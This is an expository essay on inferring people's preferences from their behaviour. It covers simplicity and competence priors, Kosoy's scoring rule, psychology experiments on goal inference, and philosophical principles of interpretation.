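Several researchers have combined a simplicity prior on reward functions with an assumption about how people choose. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes how Laurent Orseau and colleagues put a Solomonoff prior on utility functions in 2018. They assumed that an agent takes the best action most of the time and a random one otherwise, and used this to estimate whether a system was pursuing a goal or was "just a device". Fixing the planner in this way excludes the indifferent and anti-greedy decompositions from the start.

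*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows how much such an assumption contributes when an observer watches someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average shortfall from the best possible behaviour shrinks to zero, the observer can in general infer only which action the learner prefers in each situation. If the observer assumes noisily rational choice, they can bound the error in the estimated rewards. The paper notes that this assumption does not respect the limits of human reasoning, since a perfectly noisily rational person would need to know the exact value of every action.

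A proposal from 2022, *Finding Goals in the World Model*, assumes less about the planner. It builds on work by Vanessa Kosoy and requires only that people are good at getting what they want. Each utility function U receives a weight proportional to

2^−K(U) ÷ (probability that a random policy would do at least as well as the person by U)

A utility function scores highly if it is short and the person's behaviour does much better on it than chance. The zero function gets no credit for the second factor, because every policy does equally well on it. If the person does well on a function R, the reversed function −R gets no credit either, because a random policy would almost always do better on −R than the person does. Assuming that people are competent therefore favours R over −R, which simplicity alone could not do.

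Under the proposal, a person's irrational acts are supposed to lower their competence score without adding odd exceptions to their utility function. Whether that happens depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose the shopper prefers salad but gives in to the smell whenever the fryer is on. Over twenty days, with the fryer on for five, she buys fifteen salads and five doughnuts. If U always ranks salad higher, a random chooser would satisfy U at least as well as she does about once in 48 tries. If U ranks salad higher except when the fryer is on, a random chooser would match her only about once in a million tries. The second utility function therefore scores better unless the clause about the fryer adds at least 15 bits. That threshold rises to 31 bits after forty days in the same proportions, and it keeps rising with more days, so the formula will eventually treat giving in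 to the smell as a preference, however long the clause is.

Giving competence less weight would only increase the number of lunches this takes. *Finding Goals in the World Model* suggests in a footnote that the score should rise with competence up to a point and then fall, since people are capable but not perfect. That could prevent the error in the lunch example, but someone would first have to decide how imperfect the shopper is.

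## How do people work out each other's preferences so readily?

A stranger who saw the shopper buy three doughnuts would probably say that she likes them. Other strangers would agree, and she most likely would too. Nobody would suggest that she wants nothing at all, or that she hates doughnuts and always buys the lunch she doesn't want. Yet the results about degenerate decompositions apply to human observers as much as to computers.

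Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share priors, beyond simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. People can still learn from watching each other, for instance that most children prefer crackers to broccoli, but only if they already assume that people tend to choose what they like. Watching can't establish that assumption, because a planner that ignores preferences fits the same behaviour.

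Psychologists try to find out what people assume by writing down a prior and a choice model, working out what a Bayesian observer would conclude from someone's behaviour, and comparing that conclusion with what people say. A close match suggests that people judge as if they made the same assumptions, though they may reach their judgements by different steps.

### Short routes and detours

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed sixteen people 99 animations of a dot moving through a maze. The instructions described the dots as intelligent aliens, each heading for one of three marked goals, A, B or C. Each animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap. When an alien walked round the wall instead of through the gap, and its latest moves fitted A and B equally well, participants rated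 A nearly twice as likely as B. An alien heading for B could have saved steps by using the gap.

The Bayesian observer in this study used a noisily rational choice model, in which each step before the goal counts against a route. The alien therefore usually takes a short route but sometimes strays. Baker and colleagues tried three priors over goals and a rule of thumb that looks only at the alien's latest move. In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw complete routes and predicted how the same alien would travel from a new starting place. The table gives each model's correlation with people's judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

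| Assumption about goals | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did almost as well as the best prior in the first experiment, because most of the animations were easy and all the methods gave similar answers. It failed in cases like the gap in the wall, where the alien's earlier moves mattered.

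No prior matched people's judgements best in all three experiments, but in each one the prior that did so also made the aliens' movements most probable. Participants may therefore have worked out from the animations what kind of goals the aliens had, which would mean that people can learn part of a prior from behaviour. But they could do so only by holding the choice model fixed. Baker and colleagues gave the computer this model, told participants that the aliens were intelligent, and left testing whether people assume the model to later research.

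Once the choice model is fixed, a simplicity prior becomes useful. An observer can explain any wandering path perfectly by supposing enough stops along the way, so the prior gives each particular stop a low probability. If someone passes a shop on the way home from the office, that is weak evidence that they want to go there, but if they also pass it on the way home from a distant doctor's surgery, they probably do want to go there.

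In 2016 Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues used the name "naive utility calculus" for the wider assumption that people weigh rewards against costs and choose whatever leaves them best off. Liu (2021) describes cost and reward as separable causes of action in this account. Under this assumption, effort is evidence of desire. If the shopper crosses town in the rain for a doughnut, an observer who assumes she dislikes getting wet will conclude that she wants it badly, but one who thinks she enjoys walking in the rain will not. The inference therefore needs a prior over costs as well as rewards.

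### Inferring beliefs and desires together

Alice's poker hand showed that an action can leave both beliefs and desires uncertain. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, studied how people infer both at once. In one example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and round a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. The sixteen participants concluded that he most wanted Mexican food, then Korean, then Lebanese. They also thought he had probably expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, although none appeared in the scene.

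The model that reproduced these judgements began with nearly uniform priors over how much the student liked each truck and what he expected to find, so its inferences came mostly from its assumptions about how he chooses. It assumed that he slightly prefers to walk less, notices whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs correctly, and then acts rationally, with some random error. Under these assumptions, walking past the Korean truck implies that he hoped for something better, and turning back from the Lebanese truck implies that it was not what he had hoped for.

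Baker and colleagues also tested versions with one assumption removed, and a method that used only cues from the student's movements. These are the correlations over 73 scenarios:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The cues matched judgements of belief about as well as the full model did, but they needed ten weights fitted to the data and did worst on desires. In another experiment, 176 people had to work out where three food carts stood, knowing only which food the customer preferred and the path he took. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.46 to 0.63 for the alternatives.

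Baker and colleagues created 78 scenarios for the first experiment but left five out of the analysis because the student's path made no sense for a rational person. The high correlations are therefore evidence of how people interpret sensible behaviour, but provide little evidence of how they recognise a mistake.

### How much a choice reveals

Children as young as three take account of what a person could have chosen instead. In an experiment by Tamar Kushnir and colleagues, a squirrel puppet took five red discs from a box of toys. The experimenter then offered the child a red disc and two other toys, and asked which one the squirrel liked. Each child did this twice with different toys. On average, children picked the toy the squirrel had taken 0.96 times out of two when it made up all of the box, 1.29 times when it made up half, and 1.67 times when it made up 18 per cent. A squirrel with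 no preference would take five red discs in a row about once in 32 tries from the half-red box, but only about once in 5,000 from the box that was 18 per cent red.

*The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) explained these results with a model that economists use to study purchases of cars and refrigerators. In this model, a toy's value is the sum of the values of its features. The prior for these values is a normal distribution centred on zero, and the squirrel's choices are noisily rational. The model's predictions were close to the children's answers. Choices from the all-red box are uninformative in the model, whereas children picked the red disc slightly more often than chance. This difference may have been due to chance, but Lucas and colleagues suggest the children may have thought the squirrel was free to take nothing.

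Under the same noisily rational model, consistent choices are evidence of a strong preference, so the model predicts that children will notice how strong a preference is. In a study of 31 children aged about four, a puppet chose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. The children never saw it choose between A and B. Although it had picked B more often in total, 86 per cent of them concluded that it preferred A.

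Adults make finer distinctions. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, asked participants to rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item, X. Participants considered the evidence strongest when someone chose X alone over four other single items. Choosing a bundle of X and three other things over one other thing was much weaker evidence, since most people would take the larger bundle whatever they thought of X.

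Suppose each sweet is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2 units to a person, and β is 1. If the person picks sweet X over four other single sweets, the probability that X is worth 2 units rises from 50 to 83 per cent. If they instead pick a bundle of four sweets that includes X over a single sweet, it rises only to 55 per cent.

Jern and colleagues used the same noisily rational rule, with an identical prior for every item because participants knew nothing about which items people usually like. Earlier psychologists had instead proposed lists of principles, such as that a feature found only in the chosen option is especially informative. It was unclear how to apply these lists when two principles conflicted, whereas in a choice model their relative weights follow automatically. A later experiment found that participants did not expect others to choose perfectly. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman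 have compared a model of more systematic mistakes with human judgements.

### Whether other people share one's tastes

In 1997 Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik tested when children realise that other people's tastes differ from their own. An adult ate raw broccoli with pleasure and crackers with disgust, then held out a hand and asked for some food. The 14-month-olds mostly offered the crackers they liked themselves, and only one in eight of their offers was broccoli. Among the 18-month-olds, 69 per cent of offers were broccoli.

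Lucas and colleagues explain this change as a reasonable response to evidence. A child could start with a simple hypothesis, that everyone has the same preferences, and a more flexible one, that each person has their own. Members of a family tend to eat similar things, so a few observed meals fit the simple hypothesis well, and the child needs many more to notice reliable differences. However, in simulations that gave both hypotheses equal prior probability, the learner's willingness to offer crackers rose before it fell, and the experiment showed no such rise. The simulations came closer to the children's behaviour when the simple hypothesis had a prior of 0.9. That prior is plausible, but Lucas and colleagues chose it after seeing the data.

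An experiment with 16-month-olds supports the idea that evidence drives the change. The children saw an adult pick a boring toy six times. Later, 44 per cent offered the adult a boring toy if there had also been exciting toys, in greater numbers, to choose from, compared with 9 per cent if the boring toy had been the only option.

Children also group preferences by category. Two-year-olds who find that an adult shares their taste in toys are more likely to trust that adult's taste in other toys than in food. Ramachandran and Amir's simpler priors have no such structure. A child's prior is richer in this respect than many that researchers have given computers, and the child learns part of it from experience.

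### Why the judgement feels simple

Armstrong proposes an evolutionary explanation for why people agree about what someone wants. He supposes that everyone has something like an empathy module, which turns a person's behaviour into an estimate of what they want, and a prediction module, which turns that estimate into a forecast. Because humans evolved together, these modules vary little between people. Two strangers who watch the shopper therefore reach similar conclusions about what she wants, and so does she, because she applies the same empathy module to her own behaviour and private thoughts.

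On this account, her agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, since two thermometers from the same faulty batch will also agree. The strangers' successful forecasts don't show that they inferred her preferences correctly either, because a degenerate decomposition of her policy would predict her lunches just as well.

The evidence on where these assumptions come from is incomplete. Studies cited by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum found that six-month-old babies expect people to pursue goals, and that babies between six and twelve months expect even simple moving shapes to take efficient routes. By the age of five, according to Liu and Spelke (2016), children explain actions by assuming that people plan to get the most utility. But Liu and Spelke leave open where this ability comes from. The ability's early appearance fits Armstrong's account but doesn't show which parts are inborn.

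Armstrong uses chess to explain why people overlook their own assumptions. Chess masters could recognise a good move at once, but they could not easily write programs that did the same, and the chess programs that were written could not play games in general. Similarly, people find it easy to see what the shopper wants because they do not notice the assumptions they are using.

A reader suggested that a program might learn such a skill from examples, as it might learn to play teaching games of Go by watching a master play against students. Armstrong asked how the program would cope with situations missing from the examples. A program that had only watched chess masters play each other would never have seen anyone give away a knight for nothing, or set a simple trap, because no master would fall for one.

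Computers now play chess far better than any master, so a machine can acquire a skill that its programmers cannot explain. A chess program can measure its own progress because the rules determine who has won. But to check an inference about the shopper's preferences, a program would have to rely on the same kind of human judgements it was trying to learn.

### Shared assumptions can be wrong

In their food-truck study, Baker and colleagues suggest that people may be good at judging each other's movements because walking to food is an ancient activity that humans plan well. People might then assume that others are just as rational in situations where they are not. This could explain why psychologists' demonstrations of irrational choices are so surprising.

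The worker described earlier puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares. Observers who assume that she plans well and understands her options will agree that she likes taking risks. If she actually thinks the shares are safe, they will all be wrong in the same way, and asking more observers will not reveal the error.

Armstrong expects the shared modules to work best in familiar situations. He thinks modern people would find the inhabitants of seventh-century China harder to understand than the characters of *Star Trek*, who are mostly exaggerated versions of modern people. Both would still be far easier to understand than most possible minds.

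Armstrong also describes programmers who build a detector for clickbait, meaning articles that people click on but would not really want to read. The programmers choose the examples and adjust the program until its results look right to them. In doing so, they build their own judgements about readers' wishes into the program, though they may think of this as debugging. Armstrong does not object where people's judgements agree, but he expects such a program to work poorly in new situations and sometimes for other groups of people.

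One reader of his argument compared a person's values to the files on a computer. Files don't appear in the physics of transistors, yet a rough definition, such as "what you see when you click on the file viewer", works well enough. Similarly, we might define a person's values as whatever their actions satisfy better than most possible actions would. Philosophers have proposed related principles for interpreting other people. But like the competence score discussed earlier, this definition of values would count it as a preference for doughnuts when the shopper gives in to the smell of frying. People who disagree about whether she wants the doughnut would first have to decide whether to accept the definition.

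### Where human judges disagree

Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which the psychologist Joan Miller compared how Americans and Indians explain people's actions. Americans tended to explain an action by the character of the person who did it, while Indians gave more weight to the circumstances. Miller attributed the difference to the two cultures' ideas of what a person is, rather than to differences in reasoning ability, experience or information.

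A difference of this kind would affect what observers infer from the shopper's lunch. Suppose β is 1 and two observers think she is equally likely to prefer doughnuts by 2 units or salad by 2 units. The first thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that circumstances, such as a colleague's birthday, would make her buy a doughnut whatever her tastes. The second puts that chance at 60 per cent. After she buys one doughnut, the first is 81 per cent sure that she prefers doughnuts, and the second is only 60 per cent sure.

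People within one culture also disagree about which gambles are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky showed this in 1974 with the Allais paradox. In its usual form, a person first chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million.

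Many people take the certain $1 million in the first pair of options and the chance of $5 million in the second. No reward function that depends only on the amount of money can make both choices maximise expected value, because the second pair is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from each option. Whichever option is better in the first pair must therefore also be better in the second.

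An observer who insists on maximising expected value must treat at least one of a person's two choices as a mistake, although the rule does not identify which. This observer might advise the person to change one of them. Another observer may see no mistake, conclude that the person values certainty for its own sake, and leave both choices alone.

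## Which assumptions beyond simplicity could pick out reasonable preferences?

Human observers mostly agree about the shopper because they share assumptions they rarely need to state. Someone has to write those assumptions down for a system that lacks them. Philosophers tried to do this long before computer scientists, because they wanted to know how anyone could understand a speaker of a completely unknown language.

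A proposal should at least reject the degenerate decompositions, in which the shopper wants nothing, wants only to do exactly what she does, or hates everything she does. It should also reject the double reversal, which turns all her wants into their opposites. It is harder to tell whether a shopper who buys doughnuts likes them best or prefers salad but gives in to the smell.

### Charity

In the 1970s the American philosopher Donald Davidson considered an interpreter who hears a stranger utter the same sentence whenever it rains. The sentence probably means that it is raining, but this inference assumes that the stranger believes it is. The interpreter can't identify the stranger's beliefs without knowing what the words mean, or the meanings without knowing the beliefs. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, was to assume that the stranger is mostly consistent and right by the interpreter's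 own standards, and to use that assumption to work out the meanings and the stranger's other beliefs.

He argued that interpreters have no alternative. The shopper can be wrong about whether a salad contains nuts only if she is right about many other things, such as what nuts are and what they do to her. If we interpreted her as wrong about nearly everything, we would have no reason to think her beliefs were about salads.

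David Lewis set a more general task in "Radical Interpretation" (1974). Given all the physical facts about a man called Karl, we have to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Two of Lewis's principles matter here. The beliefs and desires we ascribe to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does (rationalization), and they should be the ones that someone with his life ought to have (Lewis's version of charity). Lewis suggested we should assume that Karl learns from experience as we do and shares our basic values, so that any differences between his attitudes and ours come from differences in our lives. If Karl grew up hearing false rumours, for example, we should expect him to believe some of them.

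In Bayesian terms, rationalization works like a likelihood and charity like a prior. An example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) shows why Lewis needed both. Someone claims to want a saucer of mud, and we ask what it is for. If the person doesn't want it for anything and sees nothing good about it, we no longer understand the claim.

Suppose the shopper wants a saucer of mud more than anything else and believes that buying a doughnut every day will get her one. She then has a very good reason to buy doughnuts. If she had bought salad, we could have said she believed salad would get her the mud. Rationalization cannot exclude such explanations, because any desire can explain any behaviour if we also assume a suitable belief. Charity excludes this one because nothing in an ordinary life would lead a person to that desire or that belief.

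Together the two principles also reject the degenerate decompositions. If the shopper wanted nothing, she would have no reason to buy lunch, and if she hated everything she did, she would have a reason to stop. Wanting only to do exactly what she does would give her a reason, but that wish is no more intelligible than the wish for mud. The double reversal fails because it makes her choose the worse lunch every day. One could instead suppose that she hates doughnuts and mistakes each one for a salad, but nobody with her eyesight and experience would make that mistake for long.

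The main objection is that "ought to have" expresses the interpreter's own judgement. The shopper's life could have produced either a doughnut lover or a salad lover who gives in, so charity does not decide between them. Rationalization favours the doughnut lover, since giving in is less rational. Applied strictly, it would make every act of weakness count as a preference. But Davidson accepted, in a well-known essay on weakness of will, that people sometimes act against their own better judgement. Neither he nor Lewis offered a rule for recognising when they do. Lewis was asking what makes it true that Karl has certain desires, and did not intend his principles as a practical procedure.

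### Predicting and helping

Daniel Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent really does have beliefs and desires. He called this treatment the intentional stance. We work out what the thing ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. We can predict a planet's path from physics alone, but it is hopeless to predict a chess program's next move from the currents in its circuits. Asking which move would help it win works much better.

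An advantage of this approach is that we can correct it from experience by dropping ascriptions that predict badly. Armstrong replies that prediction is the wrong test for a system meant to help, because decompositions that predict equally well can imply different ways of helping.

Armstrong accepts that our forecasts seem to improve when we understand what someone wants, but he attributes this to the empathy people share. People once found "Thor is angry" a simpler explanation of lightning than anything like electromagnetism, although anger is far harder to specify to a machine. For a system without human feelings, the simplest explanation might be that everyone is perfectly rational and has very strange wants, and its forecasts could still be perfect.

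One reader objected that simplicity might still distinguish a physical brain that competently pursues good outcomes from one that incompetently pursues bad ones. Armstrong answered that a statement about someone's preferences is an interpretation we adopt for a purpose, not a further fact about the world. Dennett would not have gone so far, since he thought the patterns we find by taking the intentional stance are real. But even if he is right, several such patterns may fit the same person, and a helper must choose between them.

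### Oesterheld's imaginary designer

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, combined Dennett's stance with Bayes' rule. He wanted to define what it would mean to satisfy everyone's preferences in a purely physical world, where nothing comes labelled as an agent. His model world is a cellular automaton, a set of cells whose values change at each step by a fixed rule. Any pattern of values on a finite group of cells is a structure, so both a person and a stone would count. The probability that a structure str, existing at time i, has the utility function u is

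P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) × P(u) / P(str@i)

Oesterheld interprets the likelihood by imagining an approximately rational designer who chose the structure to maximise u. The better the structure serves u, the more likely the designer was to choose it. But if many other structures would serve u equally well, the designer could have chosen any of them, so the probability of this one falls. We therefore wouldn't conclude that a stone wants to increase disorder, since disorder increases with or without it. Oesterheld suggests Solomonoff's simplicity prior for P(u). He expects that for meaningless structures, only constant utility functions, under which nothing matters to them, will get a high probability.

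Assuming that the designer is competent addresses the double reversal. If the designer picks the shopper's lunches by the noisily rational formula with β = 1, twenty doughnuts in a row are about 10^17 times more probable when the designer prefers doughnuts by 2 units than when they prefer salad by 2 units. A few extra symbols of notation change the prior by far too little to offset that ratio.

The greedy decomposition corresponds to a designer whose only aim is that this exact structure should exist, and this designer is harder to exclude. Suppose the shopper's real utility function takes 200 bits to describe, and 2^500 possible structures would serve it as well as she does. If the designer is equally likely to choose any of them, this explanation has a weight of 2^−200 × 2^−500 = 2^−700. But we can also describe the shopper in about 700 bits, by giving her utility function and her place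 in the list of structures that serve it. The contrived aim "let exactly this structure exist" therefore also takes about 700 bits, and a designer with that aim would almost certainly choose her, so the two explanations have similar weights. The same argument works for any likelihood that a computer can calculate, so Oesterheld's formula can give the real utility function at most a constant factor more weight than the contrived one.

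Oesterheld himself describes other limits. The calculation is impossible in practice, and using it in our world would require complete information about every particle. The likelihood depends on what a rational designer would do, which decision theorists dispute. He proposes adding up the welfare of all structures but warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. He also accepts that "true intentions" do not exist in a purely physical world, so the formula cannot estimate a hidden fact.

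### Kosoy's competence score

Vanessa Kosoy found a way to penalise contrived aims. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, describes Armstrong and Mindermann as arguing that one cannot ascribe a utility function from behaviour alone, and says that she argues the opposite. On her proposal, a utility function is a good explanation of a policy if it is short and the policy serves it in a way that no short policy could match. The score of a utility function U for a person with policy π is

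score(U) = min K(π′) − K(U)

The minimum ranges over every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility under U as π does. The score is therefore the length of the shortest policy that does at least as well as the person, minus the length of U. Kosoy assumes, for simplicity, that we already know which beliefs to use in calculating expected utility.

Suppose the shopper's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, her real utility function takes 200, and no policy shorter than 800 bits achieves as much utility by that function as hers does. The table gives approximate scores.

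| Utility function | Shortest policy that does as well | Length of function | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her real one | 800 | 200 | 600 |
| Zero for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 for doing exactly what she does | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| −1 for doing exactly what she does | 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Her real one, reversed | 0 | 200 | −200 |

The function that rewards exactly what she does gets no credit, because it has to contain her whole policy. The reversed function scores badly because she satisfies it no better than she would by standing still.

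Kosoy's score handles all these cases because she assumes that people are good at getting what they want. This is an assumption about the planner, so her proposal is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Her method needs no data except behaviour, but she could not have learned the scoring rule from behaviour.

One reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* pointed out that a general planning program can be short. If such a program is given the shopper's 200-bit utility function and unlimited computing time, it may serve that function better than she does. The shortest policy that does as well as she does would then be only slightly longer than the function, and her score would be low however capable she was. Kosoy agreed, and replied that this version is a toy model. A realistic one would count running time as well as length, so a short program that took extremely long to run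 would not count as simple.

An earlier version of the proposal uses the formula described in connection with *Finding Goals in the World Model*, which divides 2^−K(U) by the probability that a random policy would do at least as well. The result depends on how we draw the random policies. A reader commenting on *PreDCA*, a 2022 summary of Kosoy's plan for an AI system that serves its user, considered the case where all sequences of actions are equally likely. In that case, once a person has made more choices than the number of bits needed to describe their brain, the best explanation may be that they want to act exactly as that brain would. If the shopper has a 1,000-bit policy and makes 5,000 choices between two options, the contrived utility function that rewards following that policy exactly has a weight of 2^(5,000 − 1,000) = 2^4,000.

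Drawing random programs instead, with shorter ones more likely, fixes this problem. About one in 2^1,000 programs drawn this way reproduces the shopper's policy, which reduces the contrived function's weight to about 1.

Drawing random programs also changes the result for the shopper who prefers salad but buys a doughnut whenever the fryer is on. With random sequences, the formula eventually favoured a utility function that counts giving in as a preference. Suppose the utility function "salad is better" and the policy "always buy salad" each take 10 bits, and an exception for the fryer adds 15 bits to either. About one random program in 2^10 does as well as she does by the plain function, and about one in 2^25 does as well by the function with the exception. Both functions therefore have a weight of about 1, however many days go by. Watching more lunches no longer misleads the observer, but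 it still doesn't show which function is right.

Soto (2022) explains in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* why one might still expect the method to separate values from biases. Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a large basket. "Pick an apple, then a pomegranate, then a strawberry, then a tomato" describes her choices perfectly, but "pick red things" is shorter and more natural. If biases are complicated exceptions to simple values, favouring short utility functions should remove them. However, Soto worries in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* that people's biases may be too numerous and too systematic for this to work.

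People's values may also be more complicated than a crude substitute for them. A commenter on *PreDCA* compared two utility functions, one that measures happiness by brain chemistry and one that captures what people would value if they were much wiser. An ordinary person's behaviour might serve both about equally well. If the chemical version is 30 bits shorter, the formula favours it by a billion to one, and a system that acted on it might keep people's brains in vats and make them feel happy.

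A more basic doubt is whether people have any suitable utility function. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* suggests that human behaviour may come from many separate adaptations, and that there may be no utility function that describes it much more briefly than a list of those adaptations would. Every candidate would then get a low score. Kosoy answers that anyone who asks whether an AI system is good for a person already assumes that the person has fairly well-defined values. She compares such values to the sun's centre of mass, which is useful in astronomy although nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. But astronomers know that this vagueness makes little difference to their calculations. Nobody has shown the same for human values, and the two measures of happiness suggest that the difference could be very large.

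Even for a perfectly capable person, Kosoy's method may not give a unique answer. She conjectured that if the same policy is ideal for two utility functions, the functions agree closely apart from their units and zero points. A reader pointed out that the same policy can remain ideal when one changes the utility of whatever follows an action the person never takes, and Kosoy accepted that the conjecture was false as stated. She also expects nearly exact inference to be possible only for a person who already acts almost perfectly and so has little use for help. For anyone less capable, errors in the inferred utility function could cancel the benefit of pursuing it more effectively. Kosoy therefore wants to give the helper some other advantage, such as a faster computer.

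No program can calculate these scores exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes a related measure that computers can calculate. This measure adapts the maximum entropy method from inverse reinforcement learning, so it relies on a particular model of how agents choose.

### Means and ends

An observer who has inferred what the shopper wants for lunch still knows little about what she wants in other situations. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalisation problem. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He inferred this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as staying healthy, and not from the cousin's behaviour towards scorpions.

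De Font-Reaulx argues that many values are connected as means and ends in this way. He writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake, and the sum covers the other outcomes x that it affects. His formula for the impact simplifies to

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)]

The probabilities are the person's own beliefs about what o would cause. Suppose Miriam gives catching flu a value of −100 and staying well a value of 0. If she believes that a vaccination would raise her chance of staying well from 90 to 96 per cent, its impact is 100 × 0.06 = 6 units. If she thought she was already immune, the impact would be zero.

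An observer who sees Miriam get a flu jab can infer that she probably values it as a way to avoid flu, and so would probably also like to avoid a feverish colleague. A program that recorded the vaccination as rewarding in itself could not make this prediction. A program can sometimes use statistics from other people instead, as when Spotify recommends a band that a listener has never heard. But such statistics are less useful for highly personal situations, and they cannot cover a catastrophe that has never happened. De Font-Reaulx thinks that a system could still infer people's attitude to such a catastrophe, because the catastrophe would destroy so much that they already value. Inferences of this kind matter more for a powerful system, which can bring about more outcomes that nobody has seen.

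He concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex. This goes too far, because the formula explains only how some values follow from others. People may still value many different things for their own sake. His own examples of what people care about include the survival of the tiger, goals by Liverpool and a proof of Fermat's last theorem.

Miriam's behaviour also doesn't show which of her values are basic. She may care little about flu and want a vaccination certificate so she can visit her mother in hospital. The observer faced the same difficulty with the doughnut and the drowsy afternoon.

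The formula cannot exclude the double reversal either. Reversing r for every outcome also reverses every V, so means and ends still fit together. The reversed Miriam wants to catch flu and therefore dislikes vaccinations. We reject this account because she went to the clinic and we assume that people pursue what they value. An observer can use De Font-Reaulx's argument to infer many values from a few known ones, but needs another assumption to find the first few.

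De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a system should do about values that rest on false beliefs. Suppose a man enjoys smoking by 5 units and believes that it hardly affects his health. If he knew the true health risk, he would count it as −20. Smoking is therefore worth 5 units by his present beliefs and −15 by accurate ones. An observer who knew his basic values and his beliefs could calculate both numbers, but would still have to decide which one a helper should use.

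### Adding normative assumptions

That decision needs a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that researchers can find a small set of such assumptions about planners and rewards, and that enough data will then determine the rest. They want the set to be small because a wrong assumption can lead a system to make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

We still need these assumptions even when we know exactly how an agent works. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* (Armstrong, 2017) describes an agent whose whole program is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press a second button until the outsider presses the switch again, and so on. The agent may value only the first button, and then using the switch is like coercive brain surgery. It may value only the second, and then the switch is like relief from an annoying social obligation. Or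 the switch may change which button it enjoys, and it always does what it wants. The program is consistent with all three interpretations. A similar question arises when someone buys a product after seeing an advertisement, which may have informed or manipulated them.

One could assume that a person's reward function stays the same when someone interferes with their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use this assumption to define when a system overrides a person's preferences, which is when it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret. They find this definition too broad, because it also covers a system that merely fails to make the person perfectly rational. They add that a robot that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from them. Their definitions do not yet include self-determination, so anyone who objects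 to this result has to add it as a further assumption.

Other normative assumptions treat certain reactions as signs of error. Armstrong asks why we are sure that anchoring is a bias and not an odd preference for paying more after seeing a large number. One reason may be that a woman who learned that the last digits of her social security number had raised her offer for a box of chocolates would probably feel foolish. People also don't seek out large numbers before shopping, as they might if anchoring were a preference.

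Regret is another such reaction, and an observer can use it in Bayes' rule. Suppose the odds are 2 to 1 that the shopper prefers doughnuts, as opposed to preferring salad and giving in to temptation. Doughnut purchases alone can't change these odds, however many she makes. The observer assumes that people wince after 60 per cent of their lapses and after 10 per cent of the lunches they wanted. If she buys a doughnut and winces, the odds that she prefers doughnuts fall to 2 × 0.1/0.6, or 1 to 3.

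The wince is also behaviour, and it is informative only because the observer assumes what it means. If the shopper grew up in a family that regarded sweets as sinful, she may wince at a pleasure she has no good reason to give up. An observer who treated every wince as a sign of error would mistake her family's view of doughnuts for her own.

We might also examine how the person reaches decisions internally. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice's poker hand. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if the chance is below a half. Both programs can make her call in the same hand, but anyone who reads them can see that the first is for winning money and the second is for losing to Bob. This works only if the variable named as her chance of winning represents that chance.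 The variables in a human brain have no labels, so an observer would need further assumptions about what brain activity represents.

Nobody knows how many assumptions would be enough. Assuming that people are competent rules out the double reversal but does not identify lapses. Treating winces as signs of error helps identify lapses but does not show whether an advertisement was manipulative. The number probably depends on the system's task. A system that orders the shopper's lunch may only need to know whether giving in counts as a mistake. A system that manages her pension would also need to know how much weight to give her impatience, her fear of losses and her false beliefs about shares.

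If nobody else chooses these assumptions, the people who build the system will choose them by default. Any decomposition of the shopper's behaviour depends partly on who makes it, so what she gets for lunch could depend on where her software's developers grew up.

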